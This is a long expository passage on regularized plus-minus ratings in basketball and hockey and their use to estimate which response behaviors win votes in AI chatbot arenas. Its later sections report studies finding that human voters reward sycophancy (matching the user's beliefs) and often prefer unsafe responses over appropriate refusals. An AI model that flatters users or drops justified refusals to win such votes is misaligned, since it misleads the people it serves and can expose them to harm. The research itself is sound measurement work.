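Many analysts check whether the top of their list contains recognized stars. Damoulaki, Ntzoufras and Pelechrinis (2024), in *Lasso Multinomial Performance Indicators for in-play Basketball Data*, did this systematically with 322,852 possessions from the 2021–22 NBA season. They gave each of 717 players an offensive and a defensive rating and chose the penalty by cross-validation. With ridge regression, players with less than 200 minutes that season took the top 20 places on both lists.

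The researchers then removed the 232 players below that limit and compared ridge regression with two lasso versions. The first models the number of points directly, as ridge does, and the second estimates separate chances of scoring one, two, and three or more points.

| Check | Ridge | Lasso on points | Lasso on scoring chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated players at each position who made an All-NBA team | 27% | 40% | 47% |
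| Top 100 places held by the least-used players | 14% | 3% | 9% |
| Top 100 places held by starters | 28% | 55% | 47% |

The lasso lists look more sensible, but two of the checks favor the lasso almost automatically. The lasso sets weakly supported ratings to zero, which removes many players with few minutes and leaves more room on the lists for starters. The All-NBA teams are chosen by vote, and plus-minus is partly meant to find contributions that voters miss. A method could therefore score well on these checks by reproducing existing opinion.

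A surprising rating is equally hard to interpret. Karl Malone, who made the All-NBA first team 11 times, ranks only 306th in Jacobs's database. Jacobs attributes this to weak defense. He may be right, but the regression could also have divided credit incorrectly. Comparing ratings with reputations can't reveal such errors if analysts treat every match as confirmation and every mismatch as a discovery.

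Comparing ratings with another statistic has a similar limitation, since agreement is weak evidence that the ratings are right when both are calculated from the same scores. *Revisiting player contributions in regularized adjusted plus-minus models* (Grassetti, Lambardi di San Miniato and Mameli, 2026) compared its ratings for regular NBA players in 2022–23 with other measures. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, with raw plus-minus, which is calculated from the same scores. It was only 0.29 with the Player Efficiency Rating, a summary of individual statistics such as points and rebounds.

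### Goals as a precedent for votes

An arena vote records only which response won, so it matters how much ratings worsen when the outcome is yes or no. Damoulaki and colleagues tested this in basketball by recording only whether the team scored on each possession. The resulting ridge ratings were very similar to those based on points, with an R² of 0.89 between them. This is encouraging for arenas, but basketball loses relatively little information this way because about 60% of possessions produce no points and nearly all the others produce two or three.

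The closest precedent for votes is the hockey model of Gramacy and colleagues. It predicts which team scored each goal from the two teams and the players on the ice. With team effects included, its lasso penalty left only 60-odd of the 1,467 players with a nonzero rating. Four seasons of goals therefore distinguished only about 4% of players from average.

That number depends on the penalty. Gramacy and colleagues set its expected value at 15, the smallest value that stopped players with very little ice time from getting large ratings. An expected value of 4 would have given 36% of players nonzero ratings, and a value of 2 would have given 56%. A separate analysis that estimated the penalty from the data also gave about 15, which supports their choice. A zero may mean that a player is average, but it can also mean that he played too little or that the lasso gave the credit to a regular teammate.

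Including team effects changed several well-known players' ratings:

- Dwayne Roloson, a goaltender, had a negative raw plus-minus after playing for four weak teams. His rating was zero without team effects and clearly positive with them.
- Sidney Crosby's rating fell, because his team's general strength accounted for part of his success.
- Roberto Luongo had the second-best raw plus-minus in the league but a rating of zero. Since a goaltender rarely leaves the ice, the regression could compare him only with his backups.

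Luongo's case resembles a behavior that one model uses in nearly every response. The rating depends on the few cases without it.

A follow-up study shows how much the ranking depends on the other terms in the regression. Gramacy, Taddy and Tian (2015), in *Hockey Player Performance via Regularized Logistic Regression*, used 69,449 goals and 2,439 players from eleven seasons. They added effects for power plays and for each team in each season, and let a player's rating change from year to year. The ranking differed greatly from the earlier one, partly because it also rewarded playing time. Crosby now had four of the ten best seasons. Without the power-play terms, he dropped out of the top five, because goals conceded while his team was short-handed lowered his rating.

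The same regression on 1.33 million shot attempts produced a different ranking. Peter Forsberg held the top six places in the goal-based ranking by rating alone, but none of the top 20 in the ranking based on shot attempts.

### Players who change each other's value

Standard plus-minus adds up the ratings of the players on the court, so it assumes a player contributes the same amount with any teammates. Grassetti and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a study of 21 NBA seasons, from 2002–03 to 2022–23. They modeled a lineup's performance as the sum of its players' contributions plus an adjustment for that specific group of five. A positive adjustment means the lineup plays better than the sum of its players' individual ratings.

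Some of the adjustments were large. CSKA Moscow won the 2018–19 Euroleague, Europe's top club competition. The players in its best lineup had a lower combined rating than those in each of its next four lineups, but the adjustment more than made up the difference. For the San Antonio team that won the 2002–03 NBA title, the estimates suggested that David Robinson and Malik Rose did worse together than their separate ratings implied.

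In the NBA, the estimated typical size of these adjustments fell from about 4 points per 100 possessions in 2002–03 to about 1 in 2022–23. The estimates are too uncertain to establish Grassetti and colleagues' conclusion that synergy now hardly matters there, since the 95% interval for 2022–23 runs from nearly zero to 3.7 points. The comparison with Europe is also uncertain, because the 2018–19 estimates of about 6 points for the Euroleague and 1 for the NBA have widely overlapping intervals.

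The result was similar in hockey, where Gramacy and colleagues added terms for about 27,000 pairs of players and found only four nonzero interactions. The terms barely changed the individual ratings. But the study had a similar weakness, because with fewer goals than pairs it could detect only very strong interactions and may have missed many smaller ones.

Behaviors can interact too. Suppose a table adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning when a short summary precedes it and subtracts 0.1 when none does. If three quarters of tables follow a summary, a regression without an interaction term gives tables a rating of about 0.2. That is a fair average for the responses in the data, but it would mislead a developer who added tables without summaries.

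### Changing roles and playing time

A player's value also depends on the game situation, and Macdonald estimated separate ratings for different situations. At even strength, Crosby's offensive rating was 0.83 goals per 60 minutes and Markov's was 0.20. On power plays, Markov's was higher, at 1.75 to Crosby's 0.98, but with standard errors of 0.37 and 0.29, it's uncertain which player was better. A single rating combining these situations would depend on how much time each player spent in each one.

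Skills also change over time. In the 2015 hockey study, Gramacy and colleagues found that many players' ratings changed measurably from season to season. They found no player who was reliably better or worse in the playoffs, although there is much less playoff data.

Playing time causes another difficulty because coaches adjust it to performance. A player might add 4 points per 100 possessions to his team's margin when healthy and subtract 2 when injured. If his coach uses him for 3,000 possessions while he is healthy and 1,000 while he is injured, even a regression that perfectly accounted for everyone else would rate him at about +2.5. He would average +1 if the coach used him equally in both conditions. The rating therefore depends on when his coach chose to play him, just as a behavior's rating depends on the responses in which models used it.

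Teams may try less hard once the result is settled, so Grassetti and colleagues removed stints with less than six minutes left and a lead of more than 20 points. These stints made up between 2.4% and 4.3% of playing time, depending on the season. Arena data have no obvious equivalent to this filter, because votes don't show how carefully someone compared the responses.

### What carries over to behaviors

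The case for a ridge penalty also applies well to AI arenas. Sill's results show that the penalty can make useless predictions useful when there are many correlated players and limited data. The hockey results show that plus-minus can work with yes-or-no outcomes, though an analyst should expect to detect only the strongest effects.

Much of the method's success in sport depends on substitutions, because each one helps the regression compare teammates. An NBA game has about 28 stints, each with a different combination of players. In hockey, the median time between player changes is eight seconds. Coaches make many of these changes because players are tired, injured or in foul trouble. Damoulaki and colleagues cite earlier work that found adjusted plus-minus less effective in soccer, where teams score little and make few substitutions.

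Nobody substitutes response behaviors the way coaches substitute players. If a model learned in training to use headings and worked examples together, most of its responses will contain both. Some will contain only one, but often because the prompt called for it, and the prompt may also affect the vote.

Developers can run randomized experiments in arenas more easily than coaches can in sport, because they don't risk losing a championship. For example, a developer can remove the headings from randomly chosen responses. Gramacy and colleagues explain in the 2015 study that a coach could isolate the value of Duncan Keith, a Chicago defenseman, by playing him with randomly chosen teammates, but that no real coach would manage a team this way.

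## What regressions on arena votes have found

Without experiments, analysts must rely on votes people have already cast. Arena has done this publicly since 2024, when it introduced style control.

### Style control

On August 28, 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research organization behind Chatbot Arena, published a method by Li and colleagues. At the time, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on the site, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. Li and colleagues suspected that style was part of the reason.

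Style control adds four behavior differences to the Bradley–Terry regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. It divides each difference by the two responses' total, as described earlier for length, and then standardizes the results so that their coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the total suits length, but it can hide how much formatting a response has. If response B has no headers, the result is 1 before standardizing whether response A has one header or thirty, so the header coefficient depends largely on which response has any headers.

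*RSI Arena* lists Arena's 2024 coefficients beside estimates from its own two rounds of voting in 2026. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared the chatbots' responses. The ratings use 795 votes from the first round and 1,096 from the second. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Behavior | Arena, 2024 | *RSI Arena*, round 1 | *RSI Arena*, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
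| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |
| Sum | 0.323 | 0.679 | 0.726 |

In Arena's votes, a response with a length advantage of one standard deviation wins 56% of otherwise even battles. A response with the same advantage in lists, headers or bold text wins less than 51%. Li and colleagues called length the dominant factor and the formatting effects second-order.

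The estimates for individual behaviors differ between the two *RSI Arena* rounds. Bold text appears to help in the first round but not in the second, and the estimate for length more than doubles. Both changes could be due to chance. The sum of the four coefficients changes much less, as expected when behaviors occur together. But both sums are more than twice Arena's, and the coefficient for lists exceeds Arena's even at the low end of its interval in each round. Some *RSI Arena* voters were attending an AI conference and all the chatbots were fairly small, so there was little reason to expect the same values as Arena's.

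Adjusting for style in 2024 moved some models far up or down the rankings. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. The new order was closer to what people had expected, but that is weak evidence that the adjustment was right, as it is when a basketball rating puts the expected stars at the top.

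*RSI Arena* reports that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. In the paper's second round, a chatbot trained by NVIDIA led one trained by the AI model GPT-6 Astra by 93 points without style control and trailed it by 7 points with style control. In 65 extra battles between the two, NVIDIA's chatbot won 39 and lost 18. People preferred its responses, and the regression attributes that preference to length and formatting.

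Arena's implementation applies a ridge penalty to both the model strengths and the style coefficients, which makes it a form of RAPM, but the penalty is very light. *RSI Arena*, which copies the implementation, uses a λ of 0.25. Even with only 795 votes, this shrinks the coefficient of a behavior unrelated to the others by well under 1%, so the published coefficients are close to unpenalized estimates.

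Li and colleagues warned that their analysis was observational and that length might be correlated with quality. They gave the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make a response both longer and better, so length gets credit for the reasoning. They hoped to run randomized trials to find out how much this matters.

Style effects also depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that they were different in its Search Arena, where models search the web before answering. It made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default there while it studied the difference.

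*Search Arena* (2025) applied the style control method to more than 12,000 votes on responses from models with web search, using behaviors such as the number of citations and the kinds of sources cited. A count of citations alone would not capture differences between sources. In one battle about sports news, for example, the voter preferred a response that cited a news outlet's sports pages, which had more recent information, to one that cited Wikipedia.

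### Tone

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji counts and tone to style control. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, assigned one of five tones to each chatbot's side of a conversation. The researchers ran one regression with only emoji and tone, and a full regression that also included the other style features. In the full regression, the coefficients were 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists, 0.014 for bold text and −0.004 for emoji.

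| Tone | With length and formatting | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

The coefficients for a very positive tone and for headers can't be compared directly, even though both are 0.029. A response can have no headers, but it always has exactly one of the five tones, so the five tone differences in a battle always add up to zero. Only the gaps between the tone ratings are therefore meaningful, because adding the same number to all five changes no prediction. The same is true of adding a number to every player's rating in basketball, where every lineup has five players.

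The gap between very positive and neutral tone is 0.054 in the full regression and 0.088 without length and formatting. This suggests that enthusiastic responses also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted, and that tone gets some of the credit for those features when they are left out.

Even these gaps are hard to convert into win rates. Subtracting one coefficient from another is valid only if all five tones are on the same scale, but style control standardizes each column separately, which gives rare and common tones different units. This seems to have happened here, because on a common scale a ridge penalty would make the five coefficients add up to zero, but they add up to −0.029 in both published columns. An analyst can avoid the problem by leaving the tone columns unstandardized and using one tone, such as neutral, as the reference.

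Chen and colleagues also calculated how often each tone beat each other tone, without adjusting for the models. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative responses also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and mildly negative ones did so 65% of the time. The researchers suggest that some people ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke ("Roast me") and prefer the response that does it properly. A single rating for harshness averages those prompts with the ones where users didn't want harshness.

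Adjusting for tone as well as style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4, and raised Claude 3.7's.

### Reports from data science agents

*DSArena*, published in November 2026, gives the clearest example of what a joint regression changes. In its arena, users upload a dataset and a question, and two AI agents each write a full report with figures, tables and code. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on reports by agents based on 12 models. The researchers measured nine behaviors, including the time an agent took and the number of figures in its report.

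For each behavior j, they took logarithms of the amounts q in the two reports and divided the difference by its standard deviation sⱼ:

zⱼ = [ log(1 + qⱼ(A)) − log(1 + qⱼ(B)) ] / sⱼ

On this scale, going from 2 figures to 5 counts as much as going from 5 to 11. The researchers fitted one regression for each behavior and one for all nine together. Every regression included model effects and a constant for any advantage of being shown as report A. Each result is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of winning change for each standard deviation of difference, so a ratio of 1 means no effect.

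| Behavior | Report with more of it wins | Odds ratio, entered alone | Odds ratio, entered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 69.3% | 1.83 (1.56–2.17) | 1.59 (1.29–1.99) |
| Model turns | 62.4% | 1.51 (1.31–1.75) | 0.99 (0.67–1.48) |
| Tool calls | 64.1% | 1.48 (1.29–1.72) | 1.08 (0.74–1.55) |
| Tokens | 49.7% | 1.56 (1.32–1.87) | 0.94 (0.66–1.32) |
| Files | 67.2% | 1.48 (1.25–1.82) | 1.24 (1.01–1.57) |
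| Pages | 50.4% | 1.31 (1.14–1.55) | 0.73 (0.45–1.14) |
| Words | 68.3% | 1.28 (1.11–1.52) | 0.81 (0.52–1.26) |
| Figures | 57.2% | 1.51 (1.29–1.83) | 1.68 (1.36–2.14) |
| Tables | 68.7% | 1.68 (1.46–1.96) | 1.58 (1.34–1.91) |

Each of the nine behaviors looks helpful in a regression that includes it alone. When a regression includes all nine, only running time, files, figures and tables still have intervals above 1, and the interval for files is barely above 1.

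The estimated effect of token use depends on what the analysis controls for. The agent that used more tokens won 49.7% of the time, which on its own suggests no effect. Adding model effects raises the odds ratio to 1.56, most likely because some weaker models use a lot of tokens, which lowers the raw win rate even though a given model tends to win more when it uses more than usual. Adding the other eight behaviors to the regression lowers the odds ratio to 0.94. Agents that use more tokens usually also run longer and produce more figures and tables, and when those are equal, the extra tokens bring no clear benefit.

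Model effects work in the opposite direction for word count. The report with more words won 68.3% of the time, but word count has the smallest odds ratio of all nine features when entered alone. Apparently, the models that write more in this arena are also better.

Combining the separate estimates would count the same advantage several times. If a report is one standard deviation ahead on all nine behaviors and the two models are equally strong, multiplying the separate odds ratios gives a predicted win rate of 98%, compared with 76% from the joint regression.

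The researchers concluded that the other behaviors largely account for the preference for more turns or longer prose. That may be right, but there are also too few data to estimate the effects of several behaviors precisely. The interval for pages is about three times as wide in the joint regression as in the separate one (on the log scale), because page count depends heavily on how many words, figures and tables a report has. The true odds ratio for pages would have to be about 1.9, larger than any in the table, to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect. The intervals for running time, files, figures and tables widened by less than a third, so those behaviors were also the easiest to confirm.

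Running time has one of the highest ratings, probably because it gets credit for work that none of the other eight behaviors captures, such as checking results or trying a second method. An agent probably wouldn't win more votes by pausing for ten minutes before delivering the same report. Users don't enjoy waiting, and when they stopped an agent whose rival had already finished, 80.6% of those stops came within ten minutes.

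The nine behaviors also don't include whether the analysis is correct, although users cited accuracy in 48.5% of the votes for which they gave a reason. A small comparison suggests that better figures can outweigh correctness. In 37 battles, three AI judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. Users chose the more correct report in only 15. With so few battles, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to a little over half.

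The regressions on behaviors resemble RAPM but have no ridge penalty, so the results in the table are the equivalent of ordinary adjusted plus-minus. The researchers used a ridge penalty, with λ = 0.5, only to rank the models.

### Accuracy and personal taste

Fradkin and colleagues did include a measure of correctness. Their study, also from November 2026, used 115,396 Arena battles to fit the regression and another 12,921 to test it. The voters could also reject both responses as bad. For a particular user and prompt, the regression values a response as

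value = model effect + Σ ( behavior rating × amount of behavior ) − w × L(score)

The regression has 105 model effects and thirteen behaviors, including length, tables, emoji, links and hedging. An AI judge scores factual accuracy from 0 to 10. L is the penalty for scoring below 10, and w is how much the user cares about accuracy. The researchers estimated the penalty for each step down the scale separately, requiring only that the penalty never shrink as the score falls. The behavior ratings vary by prompt and by user.

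Accuracy influenced votes most, but mainly because people voted against responses with bad mistakes. The table shows how often a response with a perfect score beats an otherwise identical one with a lower score, for a user with average tastes.

| Score of the other response | Cost L | Perfect response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% |

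By comparison, a response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. More than half of all responses scored 9 or 10, so among good responses, style can easily matter more than the remaining differences in accuracy. The judge's scores are also noisy, which probably makes accuracy look less important than it is.

The study's other main finding is that users disagree about style. For tables, emoji and links, the differences between users are several times larger than the average effect.

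| Behavior | Average rating | Standard deviation across users | Users with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (one standard deviation) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% |
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 48% |

An ordinary regression would show that emoji have a small positive effect, while this one suggests that nearly half of users dislike them. A developer who added emoji to every response would gain a little on average but annoy many users.

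The spread of tastes across users is harder to estimate than the average taste, because the regression treats every battle as coming from a different person. It infers the spread from how choices vary with the responses on offer. In simulated data with known tastes, the method recovered large spreads well but often got small ones wrong. It also can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in what one person wants, such as a table one day and not the next.

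The regression predicted votes on the test battles better than simpler versions did. One measure of this is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each gave to the voter's choice. Guessing among the two responses and "both bad" would give 33.3%.

| Regression | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|
| Model effects only | 37.4% |
| Plus behaviors and accuracy, same tastes for everyone | 39.3% |
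| Full version, with tastes that vary by user and prompt | 40.0% |

Knowing what is in the responses clearly helps explain the votes. About three quarters of the improvement comes without allowing for any differences in taste. Even the regression that allows for them leaves most of the variation in votes unexplained.

Fradkin and colleagues then used the fitted regression to estimate the value of personalization. They had ten models answer the same prompts and created simulated users with tastes drawn from the estimated distribution. They compared three strategies with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on average. Choosing the best of the ten responses for the average user won 54% of the time, choosing the best one for each particular user won 65%, and telling Gemini in plain language what the user likes won 68%.

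All of these win rates are predictions, not results from new votes. The regression that predicted the votes also picked the responses or supplied the preferences the instructions were based on, so any mistake in its ratings affects both steps. Links are the most obvious risk. They account for 42% of the gain from instructing Gemini, although only 4% of the responses in the original data had any, and the regression gives a link the same credit whether or not it works. If links were worth nothing, the predicted win rate would fall from 68% to 61%.

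### What people say they want

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, from October 2026, tests whether people reward the qualities they say they value. It uses PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023, in which 1,396 people first rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then scored 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. These are scores rather than arena votes, but the regression is similar, with effects for the model and for the response's position on the screen.

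Length, which hadn't come up in the survey, had the strongest association with the scores. A response one standard deviation longer than the others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points and lists and headings added 1.9, while refusals and disclaimers about being an AI subtracted 2.1. The association with length remained, at 1.8 points, when people later compared two responses from the same model.

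People's priorities barely predicted which text features they rewarded. The researchers chose one measurable feature to stand for each quality, such as cautious phrases for safety. People who rated a quality as more important gave its feature only 0.09 points more weight on average, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.25. This may be because most of the features barely matched what people perceived. Cautious phrases, for example, had almost no relation to how safe people thought a response was. When the researchers instead measured a model's qualities by other participants' perceptions, people did give higher scores to models that were strong on the qualities they cared about.

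Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. This suggests that, for behavior ratings, asking "Do you want shorter answers?" is more useful than asking "How important is helpfulness?"

The study also supports one of Fradkin and colleagues' estimates. Because PRISM links each person's conversations, the researchers could separate lasting differences between people from changes between one person's conversations. The weight people gave to length averaged 0.23, and the lasting differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses, the same share as in the Arena votes.

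But the differences between people were hard to use for prediction. The average participant had only about six conversations, and the weights estimated from half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with those estimated from the other half. A regression with the same weights for everyone ranked 65.8% of pairs of unseen responses correctly. Adding the most helpful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while switching to a more flexible prediction method for everyone raised it by 1.11.

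The PRISM result is much less encouraging for personalization than the predicted win rates of 65% and 68%. They aren't directly comparable, because those win rates assume that the platform already has full information about each user's tastes. Fradkin and colleagues also simulated a platform that estimates users' tastes from 40 votes each, and its predicted win rate rose from 53% to 60%. But their simulated users never change their minds, and the platform is given the exact distribution of tastes. The PRISM result comes from real people's choices, although with far fewer observations per person.

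### Where the results agree and conflict

All of these regressions show that behaviors share credit, and that a behavior usually looks more valuable when it is entered alone than when it is entered with others. In the French arena, Zilinskas and colleagues found that headers and lists each lost about 60% of their association with winning when all five formatting behaviors were entered together. Bold text lost less, going from 27.0% to 19.0% higher odds of winning per standard deviation. They also tested all ten pairs of these behaviors for interactions, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests, which gives some support to adding up the ratings.

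The studies disagree about length, but there is a pattern to the disagreement.

| Study | Typical length of a response | Result for length |
|---|---|---|
| *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* | 57 words | Strongest of twelve behaviors |
| Fradkin and colleagues | 800 tokens | Strongest style behavior on average |
| Zilinskas and colleagues | 691 tokens | Behind vocabulary variety and bold text |
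| *DSArena* | 3,189 words | No clear effect of word count |

Length seems to matter most when responses are short. Within the French arena alone, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning in battles between shorter responses, compared with 6.3% in battles between longer ones. A few more sentences can complete a 50-word answer but add little to a ten-page report. A single length coefficient for all battles is therefore an average that depends on how long the responses in the data are.

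The results for formatting are harder to reconcile. Bold text was the strongest formatting behavior in the French arena and the weakest in Arena's 2024 regression. Part of the disagreement may come from scaling, since Zilinskas and colleagues used the difference in the number of bold passages, while Arena divided that difference by the total. The French result also depends on when people voted. In the regression with all behaviors, bold text went with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% when they voted after several. People who continue a conversation may read more carefully or ask different kinds of questions.

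Emoji had no effect in the sentiment study and a small positive effect in the French data. The average effect was also small and positive in Fradkin and colleagues' regression, but users were almost evenly split between liking and disliking emoji. If tastes vary that much, emoji could easily help in one arena and hurt in another with different visitors.

The studies' most important disagreement is about accuracy. Accuracy has the largest effect in Fradkin and colleagues' study, but in the few *DSArena* battles between a report with better figures and a more correct one, most users chose the one with better figures. Both findings rely on AI judges to decide what is correct. They may both be true, because an obvious factual error in a short response is easier to notice than a flawed statistical method in a long report.

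### What the votes can't settle

Two explanations fit nearly all of these results. People may like headings and bold text for their own sake, in which case style control removes a bias. Or models may use headings when they have a well-organized answer, in which case style control removes credit for part of the answer's quality.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared arena rankings with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. If formatting were only a bias, adjusting for it should bring the arena's ranking closer to rankings based on ability, but it didn't. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad summary of benchmark results, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. The ranking adjusted for formatting matched all seven benchmarks they tried slightly less well than the raw one did, though none of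 the differences was clearly larger than chance. This is weak evidence against the pure-bias explanation, and it can't settle the question because a benchmark of mathematics or coding problems doesn't measure whether an answer is well organized.

More votes of the same kind wouldn't show whether a rating is causal. Suppose headings have a rating of 0.2, so that a response with headings wins 55% of otherwise even battles. Adding headings to an unchanged response would raise its win rate from 50% to 55% if readers like the headings themselves, but would leave it at 50% if headings only accompany better-organized answers. Both explanations predict the same votes on the responses models already write, so a million more battles would narrow the interval around 0.2 without showing which explanation is right. For the same reason, a good fit on test battles is no evidence that a rating is causal.

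Analysts can add a measure of how well organized each response is to the regression, as Fradkin and colleagues did with accuracy. This helps only to the extent that the measure is reliable, and the regression may still omit a quality that nobody thought of. AI models can now label many more behaviors than the dozen or so in these studies, and can suggest new ones. This makes it less likely that an important behavior is missing, but it also adds more overlapping behaviors whose effects the regression must separate.

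## Rating many behaviors at once with AI-made labels

A program can count words and headings, but someone has to read a response to tell whether it flatters the user, hedges or is candid. Checking 100,000 battles for 20 such behaviors takes two million judgments, so researchers usually have an AI model make them. The regression then uses the labels as differences in behavior between the two responses, just as it uses differences in length.

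### Written lists and discovered lists

One approach starts from a written list of behaviors. For each behavior, a language model compares responses A and B and assigns a difference of +1 if A shows more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. The model can also score each response separately, in which case the difference is A's score minus B's.

The other approach is to look for recurring differences between responses and name them afterward. A language model can find these differences. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis (2025) had one propose principles that would explain people's choices, then grouped similar proposals. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) had a model describe how the two texts in each of many pairs differed. They then used a ridge-penalized relative of the Bradley–Terry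 model to turn the descriptions into a score for each text on each feature. On 200 synthetic cover letters with known qualities built in, the method recovered all the qualities it was meant to find.

Discovery can turn up behaviors nobody thought to list, but with a written list the analyst knows in advance what each column should mean.

### Credit for agreeing with the user

The best-known study with a written list of behaviors is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). It tested whether human choices reward sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which later led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 behaviors, such as politeness,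 truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A Bayesian logistic regression then predicted the workers' choices from GPT-4's labels.

The regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly in a held-out set of 1,000 pairs. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data to predict choices directly, was correct about 72% of the time. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is almost three percentage points, so the two were about equally accurate.

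Matching the user's beliefs was among the behaviors that most raised a response's chance of being chosen, and truthfulness also raised it. No single behavior changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a behavior rating of about 0.24.

GPT-4 had separately labeled agreement with views the user stated and with views the user only implied. The estimates for these two behaviors had the strongest negative correlation of any pair, about −0.3, so Sharma and colleagues reported only their combined effect. They also refitted the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and again leaving out one behavior at a time. Matching the user's beliefs always ranked near the top, though authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher.

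The prior was centered on zero, as in ridge regression, so each behavior was equally likely to help or hurt before the data came in. But it was a Laplace distribution, which corresponds to a lasso penalty and has a sharper peak and longer tails than ridge's bell curve. The Laplace prior lowers a large rating by a fixed amount, whereas ridge lowers it by a fixed percentage. For example, suppose a behavior differs in half of the 15,000 pairs, independently of the others, and has a true rating of 0.30. The study's prior would lower the rating to about 0.25, while a bell curve with the same standard deviation would lower it to about 0.08.

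The two priors also treat inseparable behaviors differently. Sharma and colleagues sampled from the whole range of plausible ratings instead of picking the single best fit, so if two inseparable behaviors had a sizable shared effect, each would get an interval from almost zero to almost the whole effect. Ridge would give each a narrow interval around half the effect, which shows the ambiguity less clearly.

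The regression did not include model effects or a direct count of length. Some of the credit it gave to agreement may therefore belong to better models that also agreed more.

*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) used a similar regression to choose responses. A language model scored each response on 13 qualities, such as factuality and readability, and a regularized logistic regression combined those scores with the response's length. In one test, each preference model selected the response it rated highest out of 16, and Claude 2 compared that response with a random one from the same 16. The selected response won 81% of the time when the quality scores came from GPT-3.5 and 74% when they came from a much smaller model. Responses selected by an ordinary preference model built on that smaller model won 59% of the time.

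These results show that a short list of labeled qualities can be enough to choose good responses, but not that the individual ratings are right. One of the 13 qualities was helpfulness itself, which overlaps with nearly all the others, so the ratings could credit it for the effects of more specific qualities.

### Behaviors discovered in arena votes

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which first appeared in October 2025, let an algorithm make the list. Their method has three steps:

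1. Software converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts B's numbers from A's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active in a typical pair. A feature is positive when A shows more of it and negative when B does.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the responses apart, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its values.
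3. A separate logistic regression for each feature estimates how it relates to people's choices, controlling for the difference in word count.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, including two large releases of Arena votes. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers because embeddings probably don't capture whether an answer is right. In the Arena data, 22 of the 32 features had reliable descriptions, and 7 of those predicted votes. The table shows the four largest effects.

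| Discovered behavior | Change in win rate (points) | Approximate win rate of the response with more of it | Share of pairs where the feature is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 60% | 45% |
| No sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 43% | 9% |
| Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 40% | 22% |
| Refuses the request | −31 | 35% | 16% |

The published changes look larger than they would on the behavior-rating scale because they compare pairs in which A shows more of the behavior with pairs in which B does, a difference of two steps. In an otherwise even battle, the response that refuses wins about 35% of the time, 15 points below an even chance.

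Many of these refusals were appropriate. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, one response correctly declined a toxic request and the other often contained unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. Reversing the votes in the 1,000 strongest examples before training a small preference model raised its accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on the other tests hardly changed. This is good evidence that the feature identifies the votes that led the model to prefer unsafe responses.

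The effect sizes are less certain because each regression includes only one behavior and length. A cautious refusal can count toward both of the last two rows, so adding them would count some votes twice. When the researchers entered the ten strongest Arena features together, seven remained significant. The preference for sexual content also persisted after they controlled for refusals.

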